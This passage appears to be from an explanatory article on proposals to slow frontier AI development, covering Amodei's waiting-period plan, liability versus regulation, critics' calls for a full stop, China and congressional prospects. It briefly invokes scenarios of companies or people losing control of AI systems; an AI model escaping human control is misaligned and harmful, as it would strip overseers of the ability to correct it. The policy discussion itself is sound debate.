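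One such detail is which existing model a new one must have "significantly greater capabilities" than. If the law compares the new model with the best model anywhere, only the leader has to wait, and its rivals can catch up. If it compares the new model with the same company's previous one, every company has to wait and the leader keeps its advantage. Either version would probably also help the companies with the most chips, because computing power matters more when nobody can use the best model for AI research straight away.

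Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that Sacks wants the companies to slow down voluntarily, asking for nothing in return, and would rely on product liability instead of government approval. The threat of lawsuits encourages care and needs no new agency. But courts act after the damage, and a company that lost control of its AI could cause far more harm than it could pay for. Amodei wants both liability and regulation. Mowshowitz, a severe critic of Anthropic in other respects, agrees with him on this in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026).

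Safety advocates mostly complain that the plan is too weak. Häggström had earlier compared the September essay to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon and proposing to slow down to about 50. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he says 85 would have been more accurate. He calculates that a 14-day wait for each generation would gain 84 days if all progress stops during each wait and six more generations remain before people lose control. He calls these assumptions optimistic and thinks six generations may be far too many. He wants Anthropic to stop altogether, whatever its competitors do.

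Amodei's own argument makes a longer wait harder to refuse. He says that Anthropic makes other companies safer by setting an example, and that this works best if it leads the field, but he concedes in a footnote that it still works to some extent from behind. If so, a longer wait would reduce Anthropic's influence without ending it. A total stop would be different, since a company that no longer builds frontier models can hardly show others how to build them carefully. The disagreement is then about whether Anthropic's example lowers the risk by more than its progress raises it, and nobody has measured either effect.

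Lifland's main objection concerns China. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, much longer than the American lead. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. If China insisted on racing, he would resume research as slowly as possible without losing the race. Amodei emphasizes domestic rules more and says little about international agreements in November, though he praises the White House for setting up a hotline with China to report AI incidents.

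A speed limit now has to pass Congress, and it will need Trump's signature unless two thirds of both houses support it. Lotz expects the coming shift of power in Washington to matter, as calls for new restrictions grow. But Trump called fears about AI a "hoax" two weeks before he signed the accord, and one of his AI advisers has already rejected the plan.
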